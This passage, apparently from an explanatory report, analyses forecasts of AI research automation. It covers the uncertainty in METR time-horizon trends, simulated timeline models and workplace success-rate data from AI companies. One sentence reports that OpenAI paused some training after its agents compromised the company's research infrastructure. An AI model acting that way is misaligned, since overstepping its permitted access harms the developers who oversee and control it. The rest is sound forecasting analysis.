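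A year of data is also short enough for a single jump to distort the trend. Forecasting AI Futures estimated that Claude Mythos Preview brought more than eight months of progress in two months, and suggested that unusually heavy use of compute might have caused a temporary jump. At the old pace of 15 points a year, six extra months of progress is about 7.5 points. A jump of that size in the middle of a year of evenly spaced models would raise the slope of a fitted line from 15 points a year to about 26, even if the pace before and after the jump stayed at 15.

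Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support this explanation, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out because they continue the faster trend. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. That is good evidence that the change was more than a one-off jump, although outsiders can't test those models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic redacted the evidence against the compute explanation, along with much else, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR also reported that much of the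 redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the question either.

### The forecasts of 10 November

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. (The index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, and attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI gives about 1.7.) In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The speed-up also came five months earlier than in AI 2027, although the group had recently judged overall progress to be slower than in that scenario.

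They then tried several simple ways of dating a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | What it assumes | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI gets better at choosing experiments at its recent pace, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation keep changing as they have recently | Late 2027 |
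| Uplift per index point | Each point on the index multiplies uplift by more than the last, and this factor keeps rising in a straight line | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better software alone is enough for AI to keep accelerating its own development | During 2027 |

The two research-taste dates are only two months apart, and they differ because just one of the calculations allows for uncertainty in its inputs. Of the dates based on uplift per index point, the December one relies on self-reported uplift, while the July one assumes that AI did no meaningful research a year earlier, so all the speed-up has come since. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, and the group infers that a superhuman researcher would come earlier.

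The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from AI, so their dates could be too late. But self-reports may be inflated, and several of the methods rely on Anthropic's progress in 2026. If that progress was unusually fast, most of these dates are too early for the same reason.

The group also reran the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. In a typical run, AI's research taste had already reached that of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later, because the speed-up in the remaining runs was growing more slowly than in most of the other fast runs.

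This filtering depends heavily on an uncertain number. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration but progress was only 1.3 times as fast as before, the AI-driven speed-up was about 1.24. Using the ratio of 1.4 for all developers, it was about 1.32. The group also couldn't confidently explain why 1.7 was so unlikely in its model. If the model's structure is wrong, selecting its fastest runs won't fix that.

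Even so, all the authors now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody substantially slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what doubled progress would require of Anthropic's researchers. Effective compute grows through both training compute and better software. If $g_C$ and $g_S$ are their growth rates on a logarithmic scale, then doubling the total without buying chips any faster means that software progress has to speed up by a factor of

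$$\frac{2(g_C+g_S)-g_C}{g_S}=2+\frac{g_C}{g_S}$$

At Kwa's growth rates of 2.6-fold a year for compute and fivefold for software, software progress has to speed up by a factor of about 2.6. Cotra put this factor at 2.5 to 3, then used 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimates. If research labour and experiments matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. She raised this to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of about 12.

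Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first made a similar argument and then changed his mind. In the model he used, making a team faster helps much more than making it larger, so a sevenfold speed-up is worth about 49 times as many people. A company that got this speed-up from frontier AI would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up the AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to that trade.

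The reported 12-fold uplift came from emoji reactions in informal polls on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people struggle to estimate their own uplift accurately.

OpenAI asked its researchers about trade-offs instead. The median researcher would have given up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's compute, to keep using frontier AI rather than GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3x, which would make overall progress 10 to 12% faster. The question leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 was already giving, so it understates the total uplift. But GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so the answers cover most of the period in which Anthropic sped up. They are hard to reconcile with a tenfold uplift unless Anthropic was getting far more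 out of AI than OpenAI was.

Compute for experiments could explain part of the difference. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli points out that it didn't rule out faster growth in experiment compute. If experiment compute had grown to twice its trend level, overall progress would have been about 1.24 times as fast with no extra uplift from AI. Companies also have good reason to give more compute to researchers who have become more productive, so he expects experiment compute and AI uplift to be about equally important.

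Whether progress comes from better software or extra spending matters to the forecast, even if AI's usefulness prompted the spending. Better software can speed up the next round of research without new chips, but a company that keeps doubling the number of experiments it runs will eventually have to buy more chips or take them from other uses. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought that computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck even with 900 times as much research labour, although AI could get considerably more out of each experiment. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

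Tadepalli also sees Google DeepMind's recovery as evidence against AI uplift being decisive. He notes that the company's published results on automating its own research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic, yet its public models closed much of the gap with both rivals during 2026. This is weaker evidence than the survey, because DeepMind could still be well behind on unreleased models.

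His objection to the forecast for white-collar work is stronger. METR measured progress mainly on tasks with clear answers, at a company trying to automate its own research. An automated researcher trained on such tasks might still need data from hospitals, courts or building sites to learn the work done there, and collecting it could take years however fast the research goes.

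## How uncertain is a date read off a benchmark trend?

Two forecasters can start from the same chart and give dates years apart, because a date depends on several estimates and any of them can be wrong. If time horizons grow exponentially, the wait for a milestone is

$$t=D\,\log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}$$

where $H_0$ is the horizon today, $D$ is the doubling time and $H^*$ is the horizon that stands for the milestone. There are five ways for the answer to go wrong:

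- The measured level $H_0$ is too high or too low.
- The doubling time $D$ is wrong.
- The curve has a different shape, so $D$ doesn't stay constant.
- The milestone needs a longer or shorter horizon than $H^*$.
- The benchmark measures the wrong thing, so AI reaches $H^*$ and still can't do the work.

A twofold error in $H_0$ or $H^*$ moves the date by one doubling time, however far away the milestone is. An error in $D$ moves the date more for distant milestones, because a 20% longer doubling time makes the wait 20% longer.

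METR publishes confidence intervals for the trend's level and doubling time, but nobody can calculate from test results alone similar intervals for the trend's future shape, the choice of milestone or the benchmark's relevance.

### Where the intervals come from

METR uses a bootstrap, which means resampling the existing data to see how much the answer depends on which data happened to be in it. For each AI system, the procedure is:

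1. Draw task families at random from the benchmark's 80 or so, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Draw tasks in the same way within each chosen family.
3. Draw runs in the same way from the system's attempts at each chosen task.
4. Refit the success curve and read off the horizon.
5. Repeat many times and keep the range that contains the middle 95% of the horizons.

METR resamples whole families of related tasks because a system that succeeds or fails at one task in a family tends to do the same on the others. Ten variants of one puzzle therefore provide less information about a system than ten unrelated tasks do.

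This procedure explains the very high upper limits for recent systems. Claude Opus 4.6 always failed only five of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. If we drew 19 tasks at random from those 19, allowing repeats, about 2% of the draws would include at most one of the five. In those draws the system hardly ever fails completely, so the fitted curve puts its horizon far beyond the longest tasks. A 95% interval leaves out only the top 2.5% of results, so draws like these largely determine where it ends. (METR's draws are clumpier than this, since they start with families.)

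In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa asked readers to take the error bars seriously. METR had first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper bound is about eleven times the lower, so quoting only the central estimate makes the measurement look far more precise than it is.

The intervals can also make comparisons between systems look less certain than they are. Each interval includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but METR tests all the systems on mostly the same tasks. If those tasks are easy for their length, every horizon is too long, but the gaps between systems change much less. Two systems can therefore have overlapping intervals even though one is clearly better.

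METR estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161 days, by resampling task families, tasks and runs. The interval doesn't account for the choice of starting year. The doubling time is 89 days since 2024 and 197 days since 2019, both outside the interval.

### One date worked through

Cotra gave Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A month of work is 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. Those doublings would take 14 months (until spring 2027) if the doubling time is 3.6 months, 16 months (until June 2027) if it is 4.3 months, the 131 days above, and 27 months (until spring 2028) if it is seven months.

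The table starts from 12 hours and 4.3 months and changes one assumption at a time. The second column is for a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours.

| Assumption | Months until 167 hours | Months until 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 16 | 32 |
| Starting level anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours | 6–21 | 21–37 |
| Doubling time anywhere from 107 to 161 days | 13–20 | 26–39 |
| Doubling time measured since 2024 or since 2019 | 11–25 | 21–48 |
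| Each doubling takes 10% less or 10% more time than the last | 14–19 | 23–44 |
| Horizons on real work are 33 times shorter | 38 | 53 |

Most of the uncertainty METR has measured in the date of a month-long horizon comes from the starting level, which alone puts the date anywhere from about August 2026 to November 2027. By METR's intervals alone, the doubling time becomes the larger source of error for milestones more than about nine doublings away, which here means a horizon of nearly three working years. The choice of the trend's starting year adds more uncertainty than the interval for any one starting year, and there is no statistical rule for choosing it.

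The errors can also add up. If METR overestimated the newest system's horizon, the forecast starts from too high a level and the fitted trend is too steep. Both mistakes make the forecast date too early, so the true range is wider than any single row shows.

The last row uses Naam's estimate of a 33-fold gap between benchmark horizons and horizons on OpenAI's internal work. (His estimate for Google is 41-fold.) If the gap stays constant, it amounts to five doublings, or almost 22 months. His estimate is rough, so the row is only an illustration, but it shifts the central date further than any of the statistical intervals do. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and each tenfold difference shifts the date by 14 months at this pace.

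### Checking the example

METR's November 2026 result of about a work week gives us a way to check the example, if we take a work week as 40 hours:

| Doubling time from February 2026 | Predicted for early September | Predicted for 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 46 hours | 75 hours |
| 4.3 months | 37 hours | 55 hours |
| 7 months | 24 hours | 31 hours |

The 4.3-month forecast is almost exactly right when compared with the September column. September is the relevant month because METR plots systems by release date, and GPT-6 Astra, one of the systems Faisal credits with week-long tasks, was already setting records early that month. The central forecast looks too fast if judged by 20 November, the date METR published its update.

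Forecasts that start from the new measurement also depend on which month we count from. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon reaches 167 hours in April 2027 if we count from September, and in July if we count from November.

This was an easy test to pass, though, because the starting level could be anywhere between 5.3 and 66 hours, which puts the 4.3-month trend's prediction for September anywhere between 16 and 204 hours. METR also used new, longer tasks for the later measurement, and "about a work week" isn't a precise figure. The full title of the update by Kinniment and colleagues ends with the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

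### How much the choice of statistics matters

A bootstrap interval assumes that the formula for the success curve is right. In a March 2026 research note for METR, Barry tested that assumption by fitting eleven alternatives to the same results. Some had thicker tails, some allowed for an AI occasionally failing even trivial tasks, and some assumed almost nothing about the curve's shape.

METR's formula is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. It predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so when a system fails a few of them, the fit flattens the whole curve to give those failures a higher probability. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Barry demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the changed results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled,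 to over two hours.

The fitting mistake that METR corrected that month had a similar effect. The software had applied a small penalty to steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat and the 50% horizons of the strongest systems too long.

Barry compared the formulas by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting its results from the rest. The formula that gave all the systems the same slope predicted best, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each system added more noise than information. Nguyen and Fithian later used the shared-slope formula as their baseline.

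Barry was least sure about the errors in the human times. To estimate their effect, Barry added increasing amounts of random error to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to what they would be with no error. This suggested lowering the strongest systems' 50% horizons by about 30%, but Barry couldn't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

We can convert these corrections into time at 4.3 months per doubling:

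| Change to Opus 4.6's 50% horizon | Effect on the date of any later milestone |
|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves: up to 35% lower | Up to 2.7 months later |
| Private tasks only: 40% lower | 3.2 months later |
| Errors in human times: 0–60% lower | 0–5.7 months later |

Each of these is large enough to matter, but much smaller than the 15-month range from the original interval. Barry concluded that the selection of tasks adds more uncertainty than the analysis, and that most reasonable analysis choices give results inside METR's intervals. Most of those choices also lower the newest models' 50% horizons, so a forecaster who uses METR's central figure is probably starting a bit too high.

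The corrections change the date only if they don't apply equally to the milestone. If every human time is too long by the same factor, and the milestone is based on METR's own month-long tasks, the error cancels out. If the milestone is instead a real month of work, ErnestScribbler's possible 2.3-fold systematic error would shift the date by about five months.

### Curves that fit equally well

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the task results with a Bayesian item-response model, which gives a range of plausible values for each ability and difficulty. Four shapes for the growth of ability over time fitted the data equally well: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. Their forecasts differed a lot. Moss gives these 95% intervals for the date when the horizon reaches 125 years:

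| Shape | Interval |
|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth in horizons) | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic (faster than exponential) | July 2028 to March 2032 |

Someone who saw only the straight-line forecast would think the date was uncertain by a little over two years. The two intervals together cover more than five years, and they overlap for only nine months. Each interval is conditional on its curve being right, so collecting more runs on the same tasks could narrow both without telling us which to believe. (A horizon of 125 years is also so far beyond any task METR has timed that it's hard to say what it would mean.)

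Moss also argues that METR overstates current 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten, because METR ignores differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. Suppose half the tasks of some length are easy for a system, which passes them 95% of the time, and half are hard, with a 40% pass rate. A task of typical difficulty, halfway between the two on the log-odds scale, would have a 78% pass rate. But the average pass rate over all the tasks is 67.5%, so the tasks would have to be shorter for the system to average 80%.

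The averaging argument is right, but it's less clear that METR makes the mistake it describes. METR fits its curve to successes and failures on both easy and hard tasks, so the result should already be close to an average. Barry's alternative curves also change the estimate in the opposite direction, raising the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The present level of the 80% horizon is therefore seriously disputed, and a tenfold error in it would shift the forecast date by 14 months at a doubling time of 4.3 months.

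### Simulations with sampled inputs

A forecaster can give every input a range of values and combine them in a simulation, rather than changing one assumption at a time. Lifland and Jurkovic did this for AI 2027's forecast of a superhuman coder. In the version that extrapolates time horizons, each run draws a required horizon, a doubling time, a curve shape and some smaller adjustments, then calculates an arrival date. Thousands of runs give a distribution of dates.

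One run might draw a required horizon of 500 hours, a doubling time of five months and exponential growth. Going from 15 minutes to 500 hours takes 11 doublings, or 55 months. The run might then add four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtract one because companies have better systems internally. Ignoring AI's help with research along the way, the superhuman coder would arrive after 58 months, in early 2030.

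The forecasters supplied 80% ranges for most inputs:

| Input | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Required horizon, Lifland | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Required horizon, Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time for cost and speed | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of internal systems over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

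The required horizon has by far the widest range. Lifland's range covers almost 14 doublings, or more than five years of progress at a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic's range covers eight doublings, or three years. Their medians differ by a factor of 80, even though they considered the same milestone and had the same data. This much uncertainty is reasonable, since nobody had seen a superhuman coder and METR had no tasks long enough to estimate from what horizon one would need.

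The longer the time horizon a forecaster requires, the more the shape of the curve matters. Replacing exponential growth with doublings that each take 10% less time than the last moves Lifland's date three years earlier and Jurkovic's 16 months earlier, not counting any speed-up from AI doing research.

Unlike a bootstrap interval, the simulated interval includes uncertainty about the trend's shape and the milestone. But the simulation only combines the forecasters' inputs. Lifland's 45% weight on accelerating growth came from his judgement, and more simulation runs wouldn't make that weight more reliable.

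### What moved the AI 2027 median

In May 2025, Lifland revised both versions of the model and published how much each change had moved his median forecast:

| Change | Time-horizon model | Gaps model |
|---|---|---|
| Better treatment of diminishing returns in software research | +13 months | +8 months |
| Chance of accelerating growth rises with the horizon, instead of staying fixed | +5 | −1 |
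| Uncertainty about how much progress comes from software | +3 | +2 |
| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast of growth in research staff | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast of growth in computing power | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about how quickly doublings shorten | +1 | +1 |
| **Published overall change** | **+18** | **+15** |

The individual changes don't add up to the overall changes, partly because each figure comes from 5,000 random runs and is accurate only to within a month or two.

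The time-horizon model's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 within about a month, although none of the changes to the model was a new measurement of what AI could do. The largest change concerned how much extra research effort speeds up progress, which can't be estimated from the trend in time horizons. The shift was small compared with the original 80% interval, which ran from October 2025 to 2039, so the interval described what Lifland knew much better than the median did.

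The date a reader takes from a forecast also depends on which summary is reported. In the first version of the time-horizon model, Lifland's most likely single year was 2026, but his median was August 2027, because a long tail of late dates pulls the median later without moving the peak. After the revision, the most likely year was 2027 and the median was in 2029. Both "2027 is the most likely year" and "it will probably take until 2029 or later" were roughly fair descriptions of that revised forecast, but they would leave readers with very different impressions.

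Even wide simulated distributions can be too narrow, because sampling a model's inputs can't account for a flaw in its structure. In its August 2026 forecasts, the group gave very little chance to the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred three months later, though that estimate is too uncertain to prove the forecasts were overconfident.

### How to report a date

For a milestone only a few doublings away, the forecaster should put the most effort into estimating the starting level. For distant milestones, the shape of the curve and the required horizon matter more. The gap between benchmark tasks and real work also matters more for any forecast about jobs. Reporting these sources of uncertainty separately makes sense because readers may accept a forecaster's measurements but reject the choice of milestone.

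A good report of the worked example might read: "On version 1.1 of METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66). If horizons keep doubling every 131 days, as they have since 2023, they will reach 167 hours, about a month of work, in June 2027. Uncertainty in the 12-hour estimate alone gives a range from August 2026 to November 2027. If the doubling time goes back to seven months, the central date is spring 2028. These dates are for well-specified software tasks, and a month of ordinary work at a company could take much longer to automate."

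This is clumsier than "June 2027", but readers who disagree can see which part to change. A forecaster who combines everything into one distribution should also report the weight given to each curve and at least the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

It also helps to include a prediction that people can check soon. The same trend implied a horizon of about 37 hours for systems released in early September 2026. A forecaster who recorded this prediction in February, with a range and a rule for counting from release dates, could have learned something about the doubling time long before anyone knew when the month-long milestone would arrive.

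## Do measures of automation at work agree with the forecasts?

A benchmark forecast implies changes at work that people can check long before the forecast milestone arrives. If AI can do longer tasks, it should finish more of the tasks people give it, and those people should get more done. Comparing these predictions with workplace records is the most direct test of whether benchmark scores carry over to real work.

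### From a time horizon to a prediction about work

The first step is to turn a horizon into a success rate. METR's November 2026 figures suggest a 50% horizon of about 40 hours and an 80% horizon of about eight. A logistic curve through those two points gives a 93% chance of success on a two-hour task. A curve of the same steepness gives 35% for a system with a 50% horizon of one hour, like the best in early 2025.

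The second step is to turn the success rate into time saved. Let $p$ be the chance that the AI's work is usable, and $r$ the time a person spends instructing the AI and checking its work, as a fraction of the time the task would normally take. If the AI fails, the person does the whole task anyway. The expected time, as a fraction of normal, is

$$r+(1-p)$$

AI therefore saves time only if $p$ is larger than $r$. Suppose instructing and checking take 30% of the normal time. With the one-hour horizon, a two-hour task takes 95% of its normal time, so AI hardly helps. With the 40-hour horizon, the same task takes 37%, which makes the person 2.7 times as fast.

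The effect of faster workers on a whole company's progress is much harder to estimate. Anthropic estimated that its staff's productivity uplift would have to be about ten times what it had observed to double the company's overall progress. A forecaster writing for Redwood Research doubted this and guessed that progress would much more than double if staff worked 40 times as fast. Because these estimates differ so much, success rates and time savings are better tests of the forecasts than a company's overall pace.

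### METR's trials with developers

METR ran the best-known test of time savings in 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each, in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%.

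The slowdown is compatible with a one-hour horizon. With a 35% success rate, the formula gives a 19% slowdown if instructing the AI and checking its work take 54% of the time the task would take without it. That figure is believable for developers who already knew the code and could do the work quickly themselves. The result casts more doubt on self-reports than on the horizon, since the developers thought AI had sped them up.

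The 2025 result is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, said that newer data suggested AI was materially speeding up developers. It also said that trials like the 2025 one had become unreliable.

Some developers refused to take part in the study, or withheld certain tasks from it, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. For example, suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and doesn't affect the other five. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving is only 8%.

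Many developers had also started running several agents at once, which made the time spent on any one task hard to define. If someone supervises three agents for an hour, each task is timed at an hour, although the person spent about 20 minutes on it. METR has been exploring alternatives, including software that analyses transcripts of coding agents' work. AI companies have far more of these transcripts than METR does.

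### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes using an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks given to them by OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

OpenAI published newer figures in November, in a follow-up with the same main title. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The table compares these with the success rates that METR's horizons imply, using Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours for March and 40 hours for October:

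| Human time | Implied, March | OpenAI, March | Implied, October | OpenAI, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 78% | 23% | 91% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 66% | 13% | 84% | 35% |

The implied rates are rough because they are based on an 80% horizon a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, as in METR's earlier data, and on the best system from any company rather than the ones OpenAI's researchers were using. But the gap is much too large for these details to explain. In all four comparisons, the implied odds of success are 10 to 13 times the odds at OpenAI.

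The gap looks smaller when measured as a delay. The odds of success for OpenAI's agents roughly tripled in seven months. If those odds keep growing at that rate, the agents will need another 13 to 16 months to reach the success rates that METR's horizons already imply.

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, so the figures don't isolate changes in ability. Progress will look too slow if researchers assign harder tasks as agents improve, and the success rate at any given date will look too high if they mostly assign tasks they expect the agents to manage.

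Success rates also varied widely by kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

The comparison also depends on whether human help is allowed. In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. If that was still true in October, the 35% success rate without help would correspond to more than 70% when successes with help are included. Forecasts of automation usually refer to work done without help, but an employer might be satisfied with the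 higher rate.

### Testing Naam's comparison

Naam compares horizons instead of success rates. He finds that the 80%-success horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also gives ratios of 111 and 114 for the curve in the AI 2027 scenario, but the group behind that scenario had already found that a bug made its published curve rise too quickly.

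OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check of Naam's ratio of 33. A logistic curve through the two October figures, each placed at the middle of its time range, gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. METR's 80% horizon is about eight hours, or 29 times as long, so Naam's arithmetic seems about right, though it's less clear that the two horizons measure the same thing.

METR's tasks come with full instructions and a scoring program, while a researcher's request may be vague or depend on something a colleague said earlier. Naam wants to measure this difference, so it isn't an objection to his comparison. OpenAI acknowledged in its November report that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on the more verifiable ones in METR's original set, though according to Newsroom America people disagree about how to interpret the gap.

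The success criterion is a bigger problem. Some workplace requests fail whatever the agent does, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea was never going to work. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he has had to answer. They lower an 80% horizon much more than a 50% one. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 128 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, and 15% of its tasks then become impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it now has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. Its 80% horizon falls to 5 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only to 85 minutes. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was.

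METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and the AI 2027 team guessed that this makes horizons about five times as long as they would be if top experts set the times. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know the code, a fivefold correction would reduce Naam's ratio from 33 to about 7, but no correction is needed if they are for newcomers. Random errors in the estimates would also flatten the success curve, which shortens the 80% horizon more than the 50% one.

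Naam's other claim is that the gap is growing every month. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. The March and October figures give three different answers, depending on how we measure the gap:

| Measure | METR's result relative to OpenAI's, March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of success on 2–8 hour tasks | 12–13 times | 10–12 times |
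| 50% horizon | 14 times | 18 times |
| 80% horizon | 11 times | 29 times |

The gap in odds shrank slightly, but the gap in 80% horizons nearly tripled. The last row is the least reliable, because its 16-minute horizon is extrapolated from tasks of two to eight hours. If the October success rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes and the ratio 17.

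So Naam is right that METR's 80% horizon shouldn't be read as the length of job a company can hand to an AI without checking the result. The evidence that the gap is widening is much weaker. OpenAI's agents improved about as fast as METR's trend implied on tasks of a few hours, but they seem to have made less progress towards reliability on short tasks. This is a problem for automation because if even a 15-minute job fails one time in five, somebody has to check all the work.

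### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) states that the company saw no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and that it was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute.

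These findings are consistent with each other. If 12% of changes need no human work and the rest need as much as before, each person can produce about 1.14 times as many changes. In Kwa's model of AI research, where extra labour has steeply diminishing returns, that raises research output by only about 3%. But the 88% figure doesn't rule out a much larger effect, because a change that needed one sentence of guidance counts the same as one that needed a day of rewriting.

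DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more optimistic in an interview published on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps scientists build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the October finding unless a lot changed in a few weeks or he was using the term loosely. The October report is better evidence because it was a formal risk assessment and he gave no comparable measurement.

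DeepMind's result doesn't contradict most benchmark forecasts, because few predicted a large speed-up by then. It fits the August version of the AI Futures Model better than METR's estimate for Anthropic does.

Anthropic has published a chart of the percentage of its research and development tasks at each level of automation over time. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the trend and arrived at late 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. But the percentage depends on how Anthropic divides the job into tasks, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much of the job is left. Suppose AI fully automates 90% of the tasks on a list, and those tasks used to take up half of people's time. The staff can then do twice as much of the remaining work, not ten times as much. OpenAI similarly says of its own data that as automation advances, the tasks hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort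 and become the bottleneck.

Outsiders also can't check the chart against most of what METR saw at Anthropic. METR had secured the right to say whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information, so readers at least know that most of the important evidence is missing. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and wants AI companies to compete on how much they publish. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies publish indicators of self-improvement. Until Anthropic publishes success rates like OpenAI's, nobody can tell whether its agents are far better than OpenAI's or it is measuring something different.

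### Usage and productivity statistics

Usage has grown faster than any benchmark trend would suggest. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August, at the prices outside customers pay, and $2,400 worth in October. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from over $7,000 to $23,000. Before June, agents worked less in total than people did, but by mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

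These figures measure the inputs to research rather than its output. If an agent produced as much in a day as a person does, 3.1 agent-days per human day would mean about four times the old output, and OpenAI doesn't report anything like that. Spending also rises when people switch to more expensive models or when an agent takes more steps to do the same job. The usage data do show that researchers haven't tried the tools and given up on them.

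OpenAI's measures of activity are a little closer to output. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. Researchers posted fewer requests in a main technical support channel. Attendance fell at several teams' help sessions, and one team stopped holding them so it could work on other improvements. But high-level planning still made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. Activity can also fall for reasons unrelated to ability. In July, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after agents compromised its research infrastructure.

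Official statistics cover the whole economy, but they are slower and much less sensitive. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years.

A large effect in one occupation could easily go unnoticed in that number. Suppose software work takes up 3% of all working hours and AI halves the time it takes. Total hours fall by 1.5%, so output per hour rises by about 1.5%. Spread over two years, that is under one percentage point a year, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. If AI had instead halved the time for half of all work, output per hour would have risen by a third. The statistics rule out a rise that large, but no serious benchmark forecast predicted one by 2026.

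The figures also lag behind the technology. Companies spend time and money buying the tools, learning where they help and reorganising work around them before they see any extra output. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s. The third quarter ended in September, when the first systems with week-long horizons were setting records, so even if companies had adopted them at once, the figures would include only a few weeks of their use.

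### What would count against the benchmark trend?

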